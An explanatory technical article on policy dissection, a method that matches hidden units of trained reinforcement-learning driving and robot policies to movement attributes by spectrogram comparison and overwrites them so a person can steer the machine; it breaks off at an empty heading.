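# Policy dissection: finding the neurons that control behaviour in trained reinforcement-learning policies

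## Trained control policies, their hidden units and the idea taken from brain stimulation

Policy dissection is a method for steering a trained neural network that controls a moving machine, such as a simulated car or a walking robot. It finds individual artificial neurons whose activity correlates with one aspect of the machine's movement, such as its speed, and then overwrites their outputs to make the machine accelerate, brake or turn. It does not change the network's weights. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as a way to achieve shared control, in which a person and a trained network steer the same machine together.

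### How reward trains a policy

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. At each time step an agent receives an observation, which is a list of numbers describing its situation, and takes an action. The environment returns a reward, which is a single number, and the next observation. The network that turns observations into actions is the policy. Training adjusts its weights to increase the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the driving task of Li and colleagues, the policy learns without being shown how to drive, and each further step into the future multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

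That driving task will serve as the example throughout. It runs in a simulator that *MetaDrive* (2021) describes, which composes road scenes by procedure or from recorded traffic. The observation begins with 240 distance readings from a simulated laser scanner with a range of 50 metres. To these it adds the state of the car itself, including its speed, its heading and its distance from the left and right edges of the road, and the positions of checkpoints along the route. The policy's outputs are steering, throttle and brake. The reward at each step is

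$$R = R_{\text{disp}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{speed}} + R_{\text{term}},$$

where $R_{\text{disp}}$ is the distance the car has moved along its lane since the previous step and $R_{\text{speed}}$ is its speed as a fraction of 80 km/h. The last term is zero until the final step, when the other two drop out and the policy earns 10 for reaching the destination or loses 5 for a crash or a traffic violation.

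Li and colleagues trained driving policies with two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO, proposed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), removes the incentive to change the probability of an action by more than a set fraction in one update. SAC, proposed in *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), rewards the policy for acting as randomly as it can while still succeeding, and learns from both stored and new experience. Policy dissection is applied after training with either algorithm and needs only the trained network.

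### Units, activations and the closed loop

The network here is a multi-layer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network, in which numbers pass through a stack of layers from input to output. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed curve. If $z_t^{l,i}$ is the output of unit $i$ in layer $l$ at time step $t$, then

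$$z_t^{l,i} = \tanh\Big(\sum_k w_k^{l,i}\, z_t^{l-1,k} + b^{l,i}\Big).$$

The output is the unit's activation, one number per time step. The driving policy's curve is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. The policy has two hidden layers (layers between the observation and the action) with 256 units each, so there are 512 candidates in the search for a unit related to speed.

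Researchers also use "unit" more broadly. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a unit can be any single number computed from the network's input, such as a weighted combination of many neurons. Policy dissection works with individual neurons, the simplest case.

A rollout is one run of the policy in its environment with everything recorded. A 1,000-step rollout of the driving policy yields 512 series of 1,000 activations each. The rollout also yields a series for each kinematic attribute, which is a measured quantity of the agent's movement or forces, such as speed, distance to the side of the road, or yaw rate (how fast the heading turns).

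Relating the two sets of series is hard because a policy runs in a closed loop. Its action changes the world, which produces the next observation, and that observation determines the activations behind the next action. A unit's activation can therefore both respond to the car's last movement and influence its next one. In an image classifier, influence runs only from the picture to the label, so a unit that is active on airplanes serves to detect them. In a network that generates images, the direction reverses. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) note in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* that a unit active on lamp shades cannot be detecting them, since it activates before the image exists.

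Suppose a unit's activation rises and falls with the car's speed. The unit may only be passing on the speed, which is one of the numbers in the observation. It may instead be raising the throttle output, so that the car's speed follows the unit. Or it may respond to an empty road ahead, where the car tends to go fast anyway. These units could leave very similar traces in a rollout. Forcing the activation up is more informative than watching it, but the result still needs careful interpretation. If the unit only passes on the speed, the rest of the network may respond to the high activation as it would in a fast car and reduce the throttle. Raising the activation would then slow the car, even though activation and speed rise together in the rollout.

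### A policy that takes no commands

The driving policy has no input for a passenger to request a lane change or a stop. Li and colleagues trained it on roads with light traffic and no obstacles, so it had little practice at going round a broken-down vehicle. A person who sees one ahead can only let the policy keep driving or take full control of the steering wheel and pedals. One of their four-legged robots has a similar limitation. Its sensors measure only its own body and its training rewarded moving forward, so it will walk into a tree unless someone can tell it to turn.

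The usual remedy is a goal-conditioned policy, which computes an action from the observation $o$ and a commanded goal $g$, such as a target heading, instead of from $o$ alone. To learn to use $g$, the policy needs training that presents many different goals and a reward that depends on meeting them, so an existing policy has to be retrained from scratch. Li and colleagues object that this requires changing the network, the training algorithm and the reward function, and that a person can still give commands only at the level of the goals the designers foresaw.

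The advantage of a goal-conditioned policy is that training has rewarded it for following its commands in many situations. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a policy for having one of its units overwritten, so it isn't obvious beforehand that overwriting one would produce a clean turn rather than a stumble. The reason to expect a clean turn came from neuroscience.

### Stimulating the motor cortex

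The motor cortex is the strip of the brain's surface most directly involved in controlling movement. Experimenters have stimulated it electrically since the nineteenth century, and by the late twentieth they mostly used bursts shorter than 50 milliseconds, which make muscles twitch. In *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex*, Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002) lengthened the burst to 500 milliseconds, roughly the time a monkey takes to reach for something. They lowered a fine electrode into the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys, usually set the current between 25 and 150 microamps, and filmed the resulting movements.

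Stimulating one site made the monkey's hand close into a grip, turn toward the face and move to the mouth, which opened. This happened on every trial, wherever the hand had started. Other sites brought the arm to other positions, and stimulation at 279 of the 324 sites tested (86 per cent) brought some part of the body to a repeatable final posture. The muscles involved could differ from trial to trial. At one site, stimulation activated the biceps when the elbow was straight and the triceps when it was fully bent, so the joint moved toward the same half-bent position from either side. The final hand positions varied in an orderly way across the cortex, and Graziano and colleagues called the result a stimulation-evoked map. Li and colleagues adopted the name for their list of which units to stimulate to produce each behaviour.

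The movements were coordinated but did not adjust to circumstances. When the experimenters put an obstacle between the hand and the mouth, the hand ran into it and stayed pressed against it until the current stopped. A monkey reaching for fruit stopped, moved into the evoked posture, and reached again once the stimulation ended.

Researchers dispute how far such movements reveal the normal function of the cortex. Graziano and colleagues warned that electrical stimulation is unphysiological and that a site may contribute to many movements, of which the current evokes only the strongest. The neuroscientist Peter Strick doubted that the technique could show what the cortex does at all. Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002) replied in a letter to *Nature Neuroscience* that a site works through its connections, and that nobody can study one small piece of a network in isolation. In *Motor cortex outputs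 evoked by long-duration microstimulation encode synergistic muscle activation patterns*, Capaday (2022) compared bursts of 50 and 500 milliseconds in anaesthetised cats. Both activated the same muscles, which suggests that a long burst prolongs a muscle pattern rather than evoking a planned path of the limb.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for steering a robot, which only requires that stimulation reliably produce a useful movement, whatever the stimulated part does the rest of the time. Two differences from the monkey experiments matter more. First, an electrode excites many cells around its tip, while a programmer can set one unit of a policy to an exact value without changing the other units in its layer. Second, Graziano and colleagues stimulated each site and drew their map from the movements they saw, while Li and colleagues draw theirs from recordings of the undisturbed policy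 and stimulate afterwards, so their map starts as a set of predictions about what stimulation will do.

### Dissecting image networks

The practice of labelling units from recordings came from research on vision. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, asked whether single units in image classifiers correspond to things that people have words for. They assembled images in which human annotators had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel, and ran them through a trained network. For each unit $k$ they marked the region $M_k(x)$ of image $x$ where its activation was within its highest 0.5 per cent, and compared that region with the region $L_c(x)$ that the annotators had labelled with concept $c$:

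$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Each unit got the label of its best-scoring concept if the score exceeded 0.04, a lenient threshold. Policy dissection has the same structure, but it uses a kinematic attribute instead of a visual concept and compares signals over time instead of measuring the overlap of regions.

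Studying single units makes sense only if they are more meaningful than random mixtures of units. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the 256-dimensional space of one layer's activations, which preserves all the information in the layer but replaces each unit with a blend of many. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer version that Li and colleagues cite, also report that the learned units are easier to interpret than a random basis of equal power. This is good evidence that single units are meaningful in image classifiers, but it does not settle whether they are in a small network that drives a car, because its units serve a different task.

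A unit can match a label without affecting the network's output. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) raised this problem for networks that generate images, warning that a unit may correlate closely with an object in the picture without causing it to appear. To test for causation, they forced a set of units to zero (an ablation), forced the same set to a high value, and measured how much more of the object appeared with the high value. They found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they searched for sets of units, whereas policy dissection picks a single unit for each kinematic attribute.

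Bau and colleagues showed in 2020 that changing a few units can have large effects. In a scene classifier, switching off four of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy at recognising ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The four units were active on snow, mountains, houses and trees. In a generator of church scenes, switching off 20 tree units removed 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels and revealed the walls behind the trees. Forcing 20 door units on added a door whose size and style suited the building, but added nothing when the chosen spot was in a tree. Bau and colleagues used this method to build a painting program in which the user picks "dome" or "door" from a palette and the network generates the pixels. The program is a close forerunner of shared control, in which a person supplies a rough intention through a few units and the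 rest of the network fills in the detail.

### The method and its publication

Bolei Zhou, a co-author of all these image studies, is also the last author of the policy dissection paper. The first version appeared on 31 May 2022 under the title *Human-AI Shared Control via Frequency-based Policy Dissection*. Li and colleagues dropped "Frequency-based" from the title before presenting the work at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. During revision, they also added experiments on two more simulated robots, the two-legged Cassie and the four-legged ANYmal. The sixth and latest version is dated 2 March 2023.

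The procedure has four steps. The first is to run the trained policy for a few episodes, five in the published experiments, and record every unit's activity and every kinematic attribute. The second is to pair each attribute with the unit whose activity is most similar to it in frequency content. The paper calls this matched unit a "motor primitive". The third is to work out the sign and size of the value the unit needs to increase the attribute. In the fourth, a person presses a key while the policy is running, and the program overwrites the output of one or more matched units until the behaviour ends.

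## How units are matched to movements by frequency

Policy dissection chooses one hidden unit for each kinematic attribute by comparing how strongly the two signals vary at each frequency. Li and colleagues define the matched unit as one that can steer the agent and change the attribute. Because they search for it using only recordings, they rely on the hypothesis that the unit whose frequency content differs least from the attribute's is the one that controls it.

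### Recording the policy

Over $N = 5$ episodes, a program records the activation $z_t^{l,i}$ of each unit and the value $s_t^j$ of each kinematic attribute $j$. With $L$ hidden layers of $I$ units each and $J$ attributes, one episode yields $I \cdot L$ series of activations and $J$ series of measurements:

$$\mathbf{z}^{l,i} = [z_1^{l,i}, z_2^{l,i}, \ldots], \qquad \mathbf{s}^{j} = [s_1^{j}, s_2^{j}, \ldots].$$

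The person doing the dissection chooses which attributes to record, and only those attributes can be matched to units. For the car, Li and colleagues used speed and the distance to the side of the road. For the robots, they added others, including yaw rate, pitch (how far the body tips forward or back), height and the torque at the knees.

The method assumes that each attribute has its own unit that can drive it to a desired state, but the recording doesn't test this. A policy could spread its control of speed over forty units, none of which has much effect alone, and the procedure would still select one of them. The procedure could also select the same unit for two attributes, since it searches for each attribute separately.

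### Why frequencies and not raw signals

Correlating a unit's activation with an attribute step by step can miss a unit that controls the attribute completely. Suppose a unit makes the car's acceleration rise and fall around zero in a sine wave. The car gains speed while the acceleration is positive, so its speed peaks when the acceleration has fallen back to zero, a quarter of a cycle after the acceleration peaked. The correlation between a sine wave and the same wave a quarter of a cycle later is 0. A search by correlation would therefore miss this unit, and might select one that only copies the speedometer reading from the observation.

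Delays of this kind are common in a moving body because its mass makes it slow to respond. Li and colleagues work with frequencies partly to remove these differences in timing (phase differences). Another reason is that, in their recordings, patterns of movement recurred, some quickly and some slowly, and the units' activations also had distinct frequencies. They took this to mean that each motor skill has a predominant frequency, and they cite work by Merel and colleagues on a simulated rodent, which found that different layers of a control network encode behaviour on different timescales. If a skill and the unit behind it share a distinct frequency, that frequency can be used to identify the unit.

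Discarding the timing also makes the matching less reliable, because two unrelated signals can share a frequency. The problem is worst for a walking robot, because its knees, height and pitch all move in time with its stride, and much of the network may do the same. Frequency alone doesn't distinguish these units, so the choice among them depends on finer differences, mainly in the size of each signal. The sign of the relationship is lost too, because a unit that rises whenever the car turns left has the same frequency content as one that falls. The method therefore needs a separate step to determine the direction of the effect.

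### From a series to a spectrogram

A Fourier transform describes a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies and gives the strength of each. Applied to a whole episode, it would show that the car swerved at a certain rhythm but not when. A unit that was active in that rhythm only at the start of the episode would look the same as one active only at the end. Li and colleagues therefore use the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the series into short overlapping stretches, called windows, and transforms each one:

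$$\mathrm{STFT}(d, \omega \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sum_{t=-\infty}^{\infty} x_t \, W(t-d)\, e^{-\sqrt{-1}\,\omega t}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the recorded series of a unit or an attribute, and $x_t$ is its value at step $t$. The window is centred on step $d$, and $\omega$ is the frequency under examination. The function $W$ weights each step by its distance from the centre and is zero outside the window, so the infinite sum reduces to 64 terms. The exponential combines a cosine and a sine of frequency $\omega$. Multiplying the signal by these waves and adding up the products gives a result that is large if the signal contains that frequency and near zero otherwise.

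The weights follow the Blackman window, a standard bell-shaped curve. For a window of 64 steps, a step at distance $m$ from the centre has the weight

$$W(m) = 0.42 + 0.5\cos\frac{2\pi m}{64} + 0.08\cos\frac{4\pi m}{64}, \qquad |m| \le 32.$$

The weight is 1 at the centre, 0.34 halfway to the edge and 0 at the edge. Without this tapering, the abrupt cut at each end of the window would make power appear at frequencies absent from the signal, an error called spectral leakage. The Blackman window reduces leakage to distant frequencies but widens each peak, so a pure wave also registers at the two nearest frequencies on each side.

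The centre of the window moves 16 steps at a time (the hop length), so neighbouring windows share 48 of their 64 steps. Every step is near the centre of some window, except at the ends of the episode. A rollout of 1,000 steps gives 59 full windows, each with 33 distinct frequencies, from zero up to one cycle every two steps.

At MetaDrive's default rate of ten decisions a second, the 64-step window covers 6.4 seconds and the hop is 1.6 seconds. The slowest rhythm that completes a full cycle within a window therefore takes 6.4 seconds, and the fastest that the recording can capture takes 0.2 seconds. Basu, Dominguez and Kinley explain in *Tutorial 4*, a Neuromatch Academy lesson on time-frequency methods, that the length and shape of a window both trade detail in time against detail in frequency. A longer window would separate slow rhythms better but would blur the moment at which a lane change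 began. Li and colleagues give one window length in steps, so the time it covers depends on how often a robot's policy acts.

The result of the transform is a complex number, which contains both the strength of the wave and its phase, meaning its position in the cycle. Squaring the magnitude keeps the strength and drops the phase:

$$\mathrm{SG}(d, \omega \mid \mathbf{x}) = \left|\mathrm{STFT}(d, \omega \mid \mathbf{x})\right|^2.$$

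The spectrogram is a table with one column for each time window and one row for each frequency. Each cell gives the signal's power at that frequency in that window. A steady wave and a delayed copy of it have almost identical spectrograms. For a single event, such as one swerve, a delay of two or three steps barely changes the spectrogram, but a delay of 64 steps puts the power in different windows, so the two signals no longer match.

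### The frequency discrepancy and the minimum rule

Every unit and every attribute now has a spectrogram of the same shape, so the program can compare them cell by cell. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, equation 3 defines the frequency discrepancy between a unit and an attribute as

$$\mathrm{Dis}(\mathbf{z}^{l,i}, \mathbf{s}^{j}) = \sum_{d}\sum_{\omega} \left\| \mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid \mathbf{z}^{l,i}) - \mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid \mathbf{s}^{j}) \right\|_2 .$$

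The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for the Euclidean norm, the square root of a sum of squares. Each cell contains a single number, so the norm is the absolute difference between two powers. The discrepancy is the sum of those differences over all windows and frequencies.

The program then averages the discrepancy over the recorded episodes and takes the unit with the smallest average:

$$m^{j} = \underset{z^{l,i}}{\mathrm{argmin}} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{Dis}_n(\mathbf{z}^{l,i}, \mathbf{s}^{j}).$$

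Here $m^j$ is the matched unit of attribute $j$, $\mathrm{Dis}_n$ is the discrepancy in episode $n$, and "argmin" means the unit for which the expression after it is smallest. For the driving policy, the search compares 512 units for each attribute in each of five episodes. Longer episodes have more influence over the choice because they have more windows and so add more to the sum.

The first arXiv version has the same equation 3 as the NeurIPS paper. In the arXiv revision of March 2023, Li and colleagues write it with one norm over the whole spectrogram:

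$$\mathrm{Dis}(\mathbf{z}^{l,i}, \mathbf{s}^{j}) = \left\| \mathrm{SG}(\mathbf{z}^{l,i}) - \mathrm{SG}(\mathbf{s}^{j}) \right\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{d}\sum_{\omega} \big( \mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid \mathbf{z}^{l,i}) - \mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid \mathbf{s}^{j}) \big)^2 } .$$

The two formulas can select different units for the same attribute. Suppose one unit's spectrogram differs from the attribute's by 3 in a single cell, while another's differs by 1 in each of four cells. The NeurIPS formula sums the differences, which gives 3 for the first unit and 4 for the second, so it selects the first. The revised formula takes the norm over the whole spectrogram, which gives 3 for the first and 2 for the second, so it selects the second. The norm squares each difference, which gives large differences more weight, and the largest differences usually occur where the attribute has most of its power. The revised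 formula therefore depends more on the attribute's strongest frequencies and less on faint activity elsewhere.

Whichever formula the program uses, some unit always has the smallest discrepancy, even if none is a good match. Policy dissection has no threshold like the one in Network Dissection, which left poorly matching units without a label. Li and colleagues plot how the discrepancies of two matched units change during training, but they rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1, so the plot doesn't show how close the final match is.

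One could check a match by comparing the unit's activations in one episode with the attribute's values in another. If the discrepancy stays about the same, the unit and the attribute share only a general rhythm. If it rises sharply, the two vary together from moment to moment, which is better evidence of a connection.

### Why the size of a signal matters

The discrepancy compares power, which grows with the square of a signal's size. A unit can therefore oscillate at exactly the right frequency and still score badly because its oscillations are too large. The following example shows this with invented numbers that do not come from Li and colleagues.

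In this example, the yaw rate is a sine wave that swings between −0.4 and 0.4 radians per second and repeats every 16 steps. Unit A follows the same wave a few steps late. Unit B has the same frequency but twice the amplitude, swinging between −0.8 and 0.8. Unit C outputs 0 throughout. Unit D has a different frequency and a tenth of the yaw rate's amplitude. The table gives power as a multiple of the yaw rate's power. It ignores the spread of power to neighbouring frequencies, which does not change the ranking.

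| Unit | Power at the yaw rate's frequency | Power at other frequencies | Discrepancy | Discrepancy with yaw rate in degrees | Discrepancy after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same wave, delayed | 1 | 0 | about 0 | 3,282 | about 0 |
| B: same wave, twice the amplitude | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3,279 | about 0 |
| C: silent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3,283 | undefined |
| D: faint, different frequency | 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 3,283 | 2 |

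Unit A correctly ranks first, and its delay does not raise its discrepancy. But the silent unit, which carries no information, ranks above unit B, which follows the turning of the car perfectly. Even the faint unit with the wrong frequency ranks above B. In general, a unit with the right rhythm and $r$ times the attribute's amplitude has a discrepancy of $|r^2 - 1|$, compared with 1 for a silent unit, so it ranks below the silent unit when $r$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Too small an amplitude is less harmful. A unit with the right rhythm and half the amplitude has a discrepancy of 0.75 and still ranks above the silent one.

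The match also depends on the units of measurement. One radian is about 57.3 degrees, so recording the same yaw rate in degrees per second multiplies its power by about 3,283. All four units then have far less power than the yaw rate. Unit B has the most, so it replaces A as the closest match, although neither the car nor the network has changed.

A tanh unit's activation stays between −1 and 1, but many physical quantities can exceed that range, so an attribute may be much larger than any activation. In that case, the NeurIPS formula favours the unit with the most power in the cells where the attribute is strong and the least power where the attribute has none. The revised formula does almost the same, but it hardly penalises a unit for extra activity at other frequencies. For an attribute that varies around zero, this is a reasonable way to look for a control unit, because a unit with large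 swings at the right frequency is more likely to affect the action than one that barely moves, unless its outgoing weights are small. An attribute recorded on a large scale can therefore lead to a useful unit, although the rule then selects for high power at a frequency rather than the closest resemblance.

### Why a constant part matters

Many attributes vary around a nonzero average. A car's speed, its distance to the side of the road and a robot's height are always positive. The Fourier transform treats this average as a wave of frequency zero, whose power can exceed that of everything else in the spectrogram.

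A car might average 10 metres per second, with its speed rising and falling by 1 metre per second around that average (these numbers are also invented). On a scale where a constant signal of 1 has a power of 1 at frequency zero, the average speed has a power of 100. The variation has a power of only 0.25 at its own frequency, because the Fourier transform splits a wave evenly between a positive and a negative frequency and the spectrogram includes only the positive one.

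Suppose one tanh unit swings between −1 and 1 in perfect time with the speed, and another stays at 1 for the whole episode. The first matches the variation exactly but has no constant part, so its discrepancy is 100. The second unit's constant part reduces the gap at frequency zero to 99, and missing the variation adds 0.25, for a total of 99.25. The constant unit therefore ranks as the better match, although it contains no information about when the car speeds up or slows down. The revised formula gives the same ranking, with 100 for the unit that follows the speed and almost exactly 99 for the constant one.

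The Blackman window adds to the difficulty by spreading the power of a constant signal into the two lowest frequencies above zero, which in MetaDrive correspond to cycles of 6.4 and 3.2 seconds. Gradual braking and acceleration fall in that range, so the average speed can mask the speed changes that matter most to a driver. Yaw rate is less affected because left and right turns partly cancel, which keeps its average close to zero.

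The problem takes a different form in networks with rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for any negative sum and pass positive sums on unchanged. Li and colleagues also dissected a driving policy that uses these units. Their outputs have no upper limit, so they can reach the scale of a speed in metres per second, but any unit that is active at all has a positive average. A unit may then match the speed because their averages are similar, even if they change differently over time.

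### Whether the signals are rescaled first

Standardising the signals would remove both difficulties. For each series, one subtracts the mean $\bar{x}$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_x$ before the transform:

$$\tilde{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x}.$$

After standardising, every series has an average of zero and the same overall size, so it no longer matters whether the yaw rate is in radians or degrees. In the example, units A and B both match the yaw rate almost perfectly, and the faint unit with the wrong frequency is clearly worse. The silent unit is excluded from the comparison because its standard deviation is zero. But standardising also makes a unit that varies by a thousandth look as good as one that uses its full range, even though the small variation may have no noticeable effect on the action. A careful search would therefore also require each unit to vary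 by some minimum amount.

Li and colleagues describe no rescaling before the match. The only such scaling they mention is of the plotted discrepancy curves, which happens after the matching and does not affect it. Rescaling is also absent from the instructions for the released code, metadriverse's *Policy Dissection*. The code includes two worked dissections, of the driving policy and the ANYmal robot, and anyone repeating the match needs to check how those scripts prepare the signals.

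The wording of the NeurIPS paper could also mean that the transform is applied to the change in an attribute from each step to the next. Li and colleagues define $s_t^j$ as the measurement of an attribute at step $t$, but they refer to the "change of kinematic attributes" when they introduce the transform. Using the changes would remove the average speed, since the difference between two equal speeds is zero, and would make slow movements much fainter. A swing in speed that takes 64 steps would keep only about 1 per cent of its power, and one that takes 16 steps would keep about 15 per cent.

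On that reading, the right unit's output may vary too much to match, whereas the earlier problem was that every unit's output varied too little. A speed that rises and falls by 1 metre per second over 64 steps changes by at most 0.1 metres per second per step. A unit with the same rhythm would match worse than a unit whose output is always zero if its output swung by more than about 0.14 in either direction, which is a small part of a tanh unit's range. A nonzero average output would also worsen the match, because the method would take differences of the attribute but not of the activations.

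Running the search on both raw and standardised signals would show how much scale matters for a given policy. If both searches select the same unit, its selection does not depend on scale. If they select different units, the smallest discrepancy alone is a weak reason to prefer either one, and it would be sensible to stimulate both.

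## How the sign, strength and duration of a stimulation are set

Stimulating a matched unit means replacing its output with a value $v$ at every time step for as long as the behaviour should last. The recordings used to match the unit also determine the sign of $v$, through timing information that the spectrograms leave out. The recordings don't determine the size of $v$ or the length of the stimulation, so a person or a feedback controller has to choose them.

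### Overwriting a unit

At each time step, the program computes the layers of the network in order. When it reaches the layer that contains the matched unit, it replaces that unit's output with $v$, leaves the rest of the layer alone, and computes the remaining layers from the altered numbers. If the matched unit is unit $i$ of layer $l$, the weighted sum inside unit $k$ of the next layer changes by

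$$w_i^{l+1,k}\,\big(v - z_t^{l,i}\big),$$

where $w_i^{l+1,k}$ is the weight between the two units and $z_t^{l,i}$ is the activation the matched unit would otherwise have had. The effect therefore depends on the unit's outgoing weights and on how far $v$ is from the unit's normal output at that moment. The unit also stops passing on any information, because its output no longer depends on the observation.

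In equation 5, Li and colleagues model the change in the kinematic attribute as the accumulated effect of the unit's output:

$$s^{j}(t_1) - s^{j}(t_0) = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} f(v^{j})\,\mathrm{d}t.$$

The stimulation lasts from $t_0$ to $t_1$, a duration of $T = t_1 - t_0$. The function $f$ converts the unit's output $v^j$ into a rate of change of the attribute, so stimulating a speed unit applies an acceleration. Because $v^j$ stays constant during the stimulation, the attribute changes by $f(v^j)T$. For example, if a value of $v^j$ slows a car by 2 metres per second every second, three seconds of stimulation reduce its speed from 10 metres per second to 4.

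This model suits speed because the driving policy's second output controls the throttle and brake. In a script in MetaDrive's *Action and Policy*, a car that receives the action [0, 0.05] at every step moves slowly forward, while a car that receives [0, 0] stays still. A unit that shifts the second number up or down by a constant amount would push the car's speed steadily up or down.

Equation 5 can hold only for a short time and a limited range. The braking car in the example stops after five seconds, but beyond that point the formula gives a negative speed. The formula also treats $f$ as depending on $v$ alone, although the rest of the network still responds to the observation. As the car slows, other units receive the lower speed and may raise the throttle, because training rewarded the policy for driving fast. The same $v$ could then brake the car hard at first and more weakly later.

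Li and colleagues mainly want to know whether $f(v)$ rises or falls as $v$ rises, and don't try to work out $f$ in full. Knowing the direction lets them increase the attribute with $v$ and reduce it with $-v$.

### From phase to sign

The phase difference between the unit and the attribute can show whether to raise or lower the unit's output, which the spectrogram match doesn't show. A high output goes with a high value of the attribute if the two peak together, and with a low value if one peaks when the other is at its lowest.

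Two signals have a phase difference at every frequency, so the program first has to choose one frequency, $\omega^*$. Equation 6 chooses it by

$$\omega^{*} = \underset{\omega}{\mathrm{argmax}} \sum_{d} \big\| \mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid \mathbf{m}^{j}) - \mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid \mathbf{s}^{j}) \big\|_2 ,$$

where $\mathbf{m}^j$ is the recorded series of the matched unit. This is the frequency at which the two spectrograms differ most, although Li and colleagues describe it as the predominant frequency of each signal. An alternative closer to that description is the frequency at which the attribute itself is strongest.

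The alternative makes more sense, because a phase is informative only where a signal has power. At a frequency where the spectrograms differ greatly, one signal may have almost no power, so its phase there is mostly noise. The published rule works worst when a unit follows the yaw rate exactly, because the two spectrograms then hardly differ anywhere, and the largest remaining difference could be at a frequency unrelated to turning. The two rules agree when the attribute has far more power than any unit, since the difference between the spectrograms is then almost the same as the attribute's spectrogram.

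Equation 7 takes the phase of each signal at $\omega^*$ in every window, subtracts one from the other, and averages the result over the $D$ windows of each of the $N$ episodes:

$$p^{j} = \frac{1}{D \cdot N} \sum_{d} \sum_{N} \Big[ \Phi\big(\mathrm{STFT}(d,\omega^{*} \mid \mathbf{m}^{j})\big) - \Phi\big(\mathrm{STFT}(d,\omega^{*} \mid \mathbf{s}^{j})\big) \Big].$$

The function $\Phi$ returns the phase of a complex number as an angle. Li and colleagues then rescale the average difference $p^j$ to obtain what they call the correlation coefficient, and equation 8 multiplies it by a magnitude $c^j$ to give the value that overwrites the unit's output:

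$$\rho^{j} = 1 - \frac{|2p^{j}|}{\pi}, \qquad v^{j} = c^{j}\rho^{j}.$$

If the signals rise and fall together, $p = 0$ and $\rho = 1$, so a positive $v$ should increase the attribute. If they are exactly opposed, $p = \pi$ and $\rho = -1$, so a negative $v$ should increase it. If they are a quarter of a cycle apart, $p = \pi/2$ and $\rho = 0$.

This $\rho$ differs from the usual correlation coefficient, which equals the cosine of the phase difference for two sine waves of the same frequency. The two always have the same sign and agree at phase differences of 0, $\pi/2$ and $\pi$, but differ in between. At $\pi/4$, for example, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the cosine is about 0.71. The difference matters little because Li and colleagues use $\rho$ mainly for its sign and adjust the size of $v$ through $c$.

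### A quarter cycle between cause and effect

Equation 5 assumes that a unit controls the rate of change of its attribute, but equation 7 tests whether the unit varies in step with the attribute itself. The formula for $\rho$ can fail when the first relationship holds. Li and colleagues do not discuss this case, and the example is idealised.

In the earlier example of a unit that makes the car's acceleration follow a sine wave, the speed peaks a quarter of a cycle after the unit does, so $p = \pi/2$ and

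$$\rho = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2} = 0, \qquad v = c \cdot 0 = 0.$$

The program would hold the unit at 0, the middle of a tanh unit's range, however large $c$ is, so it would not push the speed up or down. A step-by-step correlation would have missed this unit at the matching stage for the same reason. The frequency match finds the unit, but the formula for the sign then prevents the program from using it to change the speed.

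If the recorded series instead contained the change in speed between steps, it would peak at the same time as the acceleration, so $\rho$ would be 1. The table gives the result for three ideal relationships between a unit and an attribute.

| What the unit's output sets | Example in a car | Phase difference | $\rho$ using the attribute | $\rho$ using its change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute itself | Steering and yaw rate | 0 | 1 | 0 |
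| The attribute's rate of change | Throttle and speed | $\pi/2$ | 0 | 1 |
| How fast that rate of change itself changes | Steering and position across the road | $\pi$ | −1 | 0 |

The last row gives the wrong sign. Steering sets how fast the car turns, the turning adds up to a heading, and the heading carries the car across the road. Each of the last two stages adds a delay of a quarter of a cycle, so in a gentle weave the steering is furthest left when the car is furthest right. With $\rho = -1$, the program would steer right to move the car left. This matters for lane changes, because Li and colleagues control them through a unit matched to the distance from the side of the road.

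In a real vehicle, air resistance and friction hold back a fast car more than a slow one, so when the throttle varies slowly, the speed lags by less than a quarter of a cycle. The coefficient is then between 0 and 1, so it has the right sign. It is closest to 0 when the throttle varies quickly.

As with the match, the paper doesn't make clear which series the program analyses, so anyone reusing the method should check the dissection scripts that metadriverse released. It is safer to pick an attribute that the unit could affect almost at once, such as a car's yaw rate rather than its heading.

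### An average that sets the sign wrongly

The nonzero average that can spoil the match for a car's speed can also spoil the sign, because it usually makes zero the strongest frequency. At frequency zero, a signal's phase shows only whether its average is positive or negative. A unit that rises and falls with the speed but has an average of −0.3 would be half a cycle out of phase with the speed, and $\rho$ would be −1. The program would then lower the unit's output when it was meant to speed up the car. Equation 6 allows this error because the spectrograms of the speed and of a tanh unit usually differ most at frequency zero. Choosing the attribute's own strongest frequency would not help, since that is usually zero as well. Subtracting the average from each series beforehand would prevent the error.

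### Averaging angles

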